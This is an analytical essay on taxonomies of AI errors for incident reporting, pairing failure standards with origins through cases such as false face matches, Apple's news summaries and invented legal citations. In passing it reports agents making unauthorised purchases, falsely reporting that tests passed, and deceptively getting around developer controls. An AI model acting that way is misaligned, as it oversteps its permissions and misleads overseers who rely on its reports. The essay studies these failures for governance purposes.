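| Wang and colleagues | What the user could do | Insufficient control |
| Kumar and colleagues | Several separate facts | The agent acted, and the harm was real |

These descriptions are all reasonable, but none explains why the agent ignored an instruction to change nothing. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, distinguish schemes that classify why an incident happened from those that classify the harm it caused. They think a database can usefully include both kinds, because they answer different questions.

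### A grid of standards and origins

A simple grid can classify errors by which standard the system failed to meet and where the failure originated. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates types of false output from their causes, which it divides into the data, the model and the prompt. The grid extends this approach to classifiers and agents.

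It has five standards:

- Truth: the system stated something false.
- Source: its output disagrees with the document, picture or record that it was reporting.
- Equal treatment: it handled like cases differently.
- Instruction: it did not do what someone asked.
- Authorisation: it did something that nobody had permitted.

The standards of authorisation and instruction are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card without his approval, which broke the standard of authorisation. If it had only returned a list of expensive eggs, it would have broken the standard of instruction.

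The other side of the grid has five origins:

| Origin | What went wrong | Who can usually act |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training examples were false, missing or skewed | The developer |
| Training objective | Training rewarded unwanted behaviour, such as guessing | The developer |
| Generalisation | The system learned a pattern that does not hold in this case | The developer, or a buyer who limits its use |
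| Retrieval or tools | A search or another program returned the wrong thing, or nothing | The company that built the product |
| Deployment and use | Someone chose poor settings, permissions or instructions, or misused the result | The organisation using the system |

The standard an error violates and the origin of the error can vary independently. Shao recounts that in February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The answer was false, but it matched its source, and the error came from retrieval.

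### A false face match, an added fact and a false report

The table lists possible origins for three failures. These origins are hypotheses for an investigator to test, and more than one may apply to the same event.

| | False face match | Summary that adds a fact | Agent's false report that tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Truth | Source | Source, since the log shows otherwise |
| Data | Few training photographs of people like the suspect | Similar stories in the training text usually included that fact | Training text is full of reports that tests passed |
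| Training objective | Training rewarded finding a match more than avoiding a false one | Graders preferred fuller summaries | Graders rewarded reports of success |
| Generalisation | The system learned from sharp photographs and received a blurred one | The article had an unusual structure | The agent lost track during a long task |
| Retrieval or tools | The database has the wrong name on a photograph | The program fed in two articles as one | The testing tool returned an unclear message |
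| Deployment and use | The police set a low threshold | Nobody checks summaries before they go out | A time limit stopped the tests |

Face matching shows why the origin of an error affects who should act on it. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports pairs above a threshold. Police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false match, and Raji and colleagues describe several ways such matches arise. In one year, the Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their searches. Better training data might help a little with those searches, but a rule against using unsuitable photographs would help more, and the police could introduce it themselves.

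The threshold was the issue when the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition. Using the default setting, the group compared members of the US Congress with a database of police photographs and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of 95% or 99%, but its own promotional material had used 80% or 85%. At least one police client said it had not known it needed to change the default. Amazon could therefore have reduced the false matches by raising the default threshold, without retraining the model, though a higher threshold also misses more true matches.

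People of colour accounted for a disproportionate share of the 28, so the software also failed the standard of equal treatment. The disparity was visible only across many searches, so a report on one arrest can establish that a match was false but not that the system is biased.

Even a very accurate face matcher can produce false matches if the database is large enough. If it wrongly pairs two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, a search of a million photographs will return about ten strangers. Officers can cope with that if they treat the results as leads, but an officer who treats the top result as an identification may arrest one of those strangers.

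Apple's news summary feature added a fact when it condensed BBC alerts about a darts semi-final into a notification that Luke Littler had won the championship, before the final took place. Littler later won the final, which made the notification true, but it still did not match the alerts. Anyone who had the alerts could see which standard the summary broke, though the mechanism is much harder to see from outside. Wang and colleagues file the case under "no timely intervention", because the system produced and sent the notification in a single step. That category suggests a remedy, checking summaries before sending them, which would work whatever had led the model to add the fact.

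Checking the log will reveal an agent's false report that its tests passed, but finding where the error began is harder, especially when several agents took part. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tested automated methods for doing this. In one setting, they identified the responsible agent 52% to 69% of the time and the decisive step only 23% to 38% of the time.

### One invented citation, five possible origins

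Deloitte's A$440,000 report for an Australian government department contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Wang and colleagues note that an academic outside the firm caught the errors after publication, and that the firm's tools had used OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Knowing which model it was does not settle why the quotation appeared. Suppose a law firm finds an invented case in a draft and wants to know the reason:

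| Possible origin | Test | Repair | Who can act | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective: the model had no case to offer and guessed | Ask several times, and allow "I found none" | Reward abstention in training | Developer | Rarer if developers stop rewarding guesses |
| Data: the model repeated a fake case from its training text | See whether the same case recurs, and search for it online | Correct or outweigh the false text | Developer | Could grow as invented cases spread online |
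| Generalisation: the model merged two real cases | Look up the names and the reference number separately | Copy citations from a database instead of generating them | Software company | Probably rarer in better models, but hard to notice |
| Retrieval or tools: the search failed and the model filled the gap | Read the search log | Stop the draft when a search fails | Software company | Could recur with any model until someone fixes the tool |
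| Deployment and use: the firm's template demands ten cases | Remove the demand and ask again | Change the template | Law firm | Could recur with any model that tries hard to comply |

The tests only suggest where an error came from. Answers that vary suggest a guess, but a template that demands ten cases could be pushing the model to guess, so the firm would have to repeat the test with and without the template. An error can also have more than one origin. A model that invents a case after a failed search may do so because its training rewarded guesses, and then both the software company and the developer could prevent the next invented case.

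Misdiagnosing an AI error can make it worse. Beyer (2026), in *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, argues that "hallucination" covers six error patterns with different remedies. For example, more source material helps a model that is filling a gap but harms one that is already drawing on the wrong material. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, since it comes from more than 660 hours Beyer spent on legal research with the chatbot Claude, which also helped write the taxonomy.

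The firm can protect its client without a diagnosis by checking every citation against court records. The diagnosis matters more to the developer and the software company, who have to choose a fix, and to anyone forecasting whether next year's model will have the same fault.

### What greater precision would change

A user who reports that "the AI hallucinated" gives a developer very little information. The report "It cited a case that does not exist, and gave a different one when I asked again" is only a line longer, but it lets the developer rule out several explanations and requires no technical terms.

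A hospital buying software that summarises patients' records could ask the seller for separate figures on how often a summary contradicts the record, adds information not in it, or leaves out a drug or an allergy. A single hallucination rate might combine the first two and omit the third. The contract could also state who must act on errors from each source. The seller may not have to fix errors caused by the hospital's own settings, but if the seller's default settings cause an error, as with Rekognition's threshold, the hospital should not have to discover this by itself.

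Public incident databases would need more fields as well as better labels. Wang and colleagues built their collection from the two main repositories and found that neither records how independently an agent was working, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether anyone had to approve them, or whether the damage was reversible. These facts often determine the remedy. For example, if an agent deletes a file, the safeguards needed depend on whether the user approved the deletion without reading the request or nobody was asked.

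The databases also define "incident" differently. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates incidents that led to harm from hazards that plausibly could lead to it. A journalist who compared their totals would be comparing different things, even if both used the same words for every failure.

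Incident counts can also mislead risk assessors, as Kumar and colleagues illustrate with their own registry. Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 events (38%), including 87 of the 92 failures that involved no attacker but only 2 of the 199 weaknesses that researchers or companies had found and disclosed. The 38% therefore mostly reflects how many events of each type the registry contains, and is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are. Someone who called all 487 "AI failures" and quoted the percentage would mislead readers, even without using a metaphor.

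Classifying errors precisely also exposes gaps in testing. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of whether outsiders can trick an agent into misbehaving. Every test involves an attacker, so an agent could get a perfect score and still delete a customer's database unprompted.

### Whether finer categories have improved decisions

The most direct evidence comes from Cemri and colleagues, who used their categories to find weaknesses in a multi-agent system and changed its design to address them. Two of the changes raised task success by 9.4% and 15.6%. This shows that the categories can lead engineers to useful repairs, but nobody tested whether they work better than a careful reading of the same records without categories.

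*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found the categories informative when it applied them to agents running on three models. "Incorrect verification", in which an agent approves a wrong result, appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. A developer could reasonably work on verification first. The category is less useful for detecting failures in GPT-OSS-120B, since it also appeared in half of that model's successful runs.

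Beyer cites another 2026 system, PreFlect, which extracts common planning errors from an agent's past work and uses them to check new plans. It improved results by 17% on one benchmark and 13% on another. Here a program used the error categories, and Beyer says it is still an open question whether people would benefit as much.

Aviation and medicine often serve as models in this debate. Beyer praises the shared vocabulary of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report problems, and medicine's "Swiss cheese" model, which traces an accident through the holes in several layers of defence. Raji and colleagues point to the thorough accident investigations of the US National Transportation Safety Board. These are good reasons to collect and investigate reports, but neither Beyer nor Raji and colleagues compare decisions made with and without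 fine categories. The aviation system also includes voluntary reporting and people whose job is to analyse the reports, so its success would not show how much the vocabulary contributed.

The fourth step of the distortion claim has yet to be tested on the public, officials and buyers. The test would compare the remedies people choose when they are given the grid, the usual words or a plain description.

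### Unknown causes, overlaps and disagreements

The most serious objection is that people rarely know the cause when they report a failure. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, tried to infer technical causes from public reports in the AI Incident Database. Experts labelled 41 incidents and marked each label "known" or "potential". The labels covered the systems' goals and methods as well as the causes of failure, and about 51% of them were only potential. The experts listed an average of 3.78 possible causes per incident. A newspaper that had to name one cause on the day of a failure would often be wrong.

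People with access to internal records are much better at finding causes. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes how engineers sorted 156 incidents in a working AI service into four root causes. When they labelled a sample of 31 again, about 90% of the labels matched. So causes can often be found, but mainly by the company that has the logs, and it may prefer not to publish them.

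Categories also overlap. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) had one category for hallucination and another for legal liability, and invented legal citations fitted both. The author and a second annotator both chose liability, so anyone who later used the data to count hallucinations would miss these cases. The problem is that annotators had to choose one label, although hallucination is a mechanism and legal liability is a consequence. Separate fields for the standard, the origin and the harm would remove this conflict, but origins could still overlap, as when a failed search combines with a habit of guessing. A form should therefore allow more than one origin. Wang and colleagues allow several categories per incident for this reason.

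Annotators disagree too, though less than one might expect. Researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people give the same label to 90% of incidents and would do so for 30% by chance, kappa is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. Cemri and colleagues report 0.88, and Wang and colleagues 0.74 to 0.93 depending on the category. These figures are high, but they come from people who had helped write the categories or had studied them closely. Wang and colleagues revised their definitions more than sixteen times before measuring agreement. Busy officials with a two-page guide would probably agree less often. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two people who read the same misleading news story can make the same wrong guess.

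AI annotators do not yet solve this. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that AI judges given the same inputs and definitions could still disagree about the detailed cause of an error.

Typologies also go out of date. Microsoft published its agent taxonomy in April 2025 and, after a year of testing, added seven categories in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classified failures among agents that keep their information private from each other. It found that its categories only approximately matched those of Cemri and colleagues, and that some had no counterpart. Each revision makes failures harder to compare from year to year. Standards such as truth and authorisation should last longer than categories based on how a technology works, because they describe what people want from a system.

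News stories do not need the whole typology, and the public will not learn 14 kinds of failure, or the 22 that Beyer lists. A reporter can write "The agent spent money without permission," which names the standard in words that everyone knows. Engineers can keep using the detailed categories.

### Reporting the standard first

These objections suggest a compromise: people could report the broken standard at once and add the mechanism when they know it. The first report on an invented citation might read: "The brief cites a case that does not exist. The firm is investigating how it got there." A later report could add that a search had failed and the software had not stopped. Kumar and colleagues already mark unknown facts in their registry, and the labels "known" and "potential" would let people record an early suspicion without presenting it as a finding.

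Experts too are less likely to have to withdraw a claim if they leave the cause open. If Anthropic had said only that its agents acted outside their authorisation, it would not have had to withdraw its description of their intrusions as closer to operational failures.

Some legal rules already fit this order. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act's deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. It is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen in other cases. Few companies could complete a technical diagnosis in two days. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice that also called for a root cause analysis from developers of the most capable models, including "as far as possible" the factors that led to the harmful output.

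California's law on the most advanced models is harder to fit into this scheme. Developers must report when a model uses "deceptive techniques" to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company that finds a false report by an agent therefore has to judge whether it was deception before it knows whether it must disclose it. A company that prefers to call it a hallucination might conclude that it has nothing to disclose. Requiring developers to report any false statement that helped a model get past its controls, whatever the cause, would remove that choice, but it would also produce many more reports about harmless mistakes.

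The compromise also depends on someone writing the second report. News outlets turn to other stories, and the company with the logs may have little reason to publish an embarrassing diagnosis. Without a deadline for the follow-up, or an investigator with access to the records, most database entries could stay at "cause unknown". That label would be more accurate than a confident guess, but it would not help a developer choose a repair.
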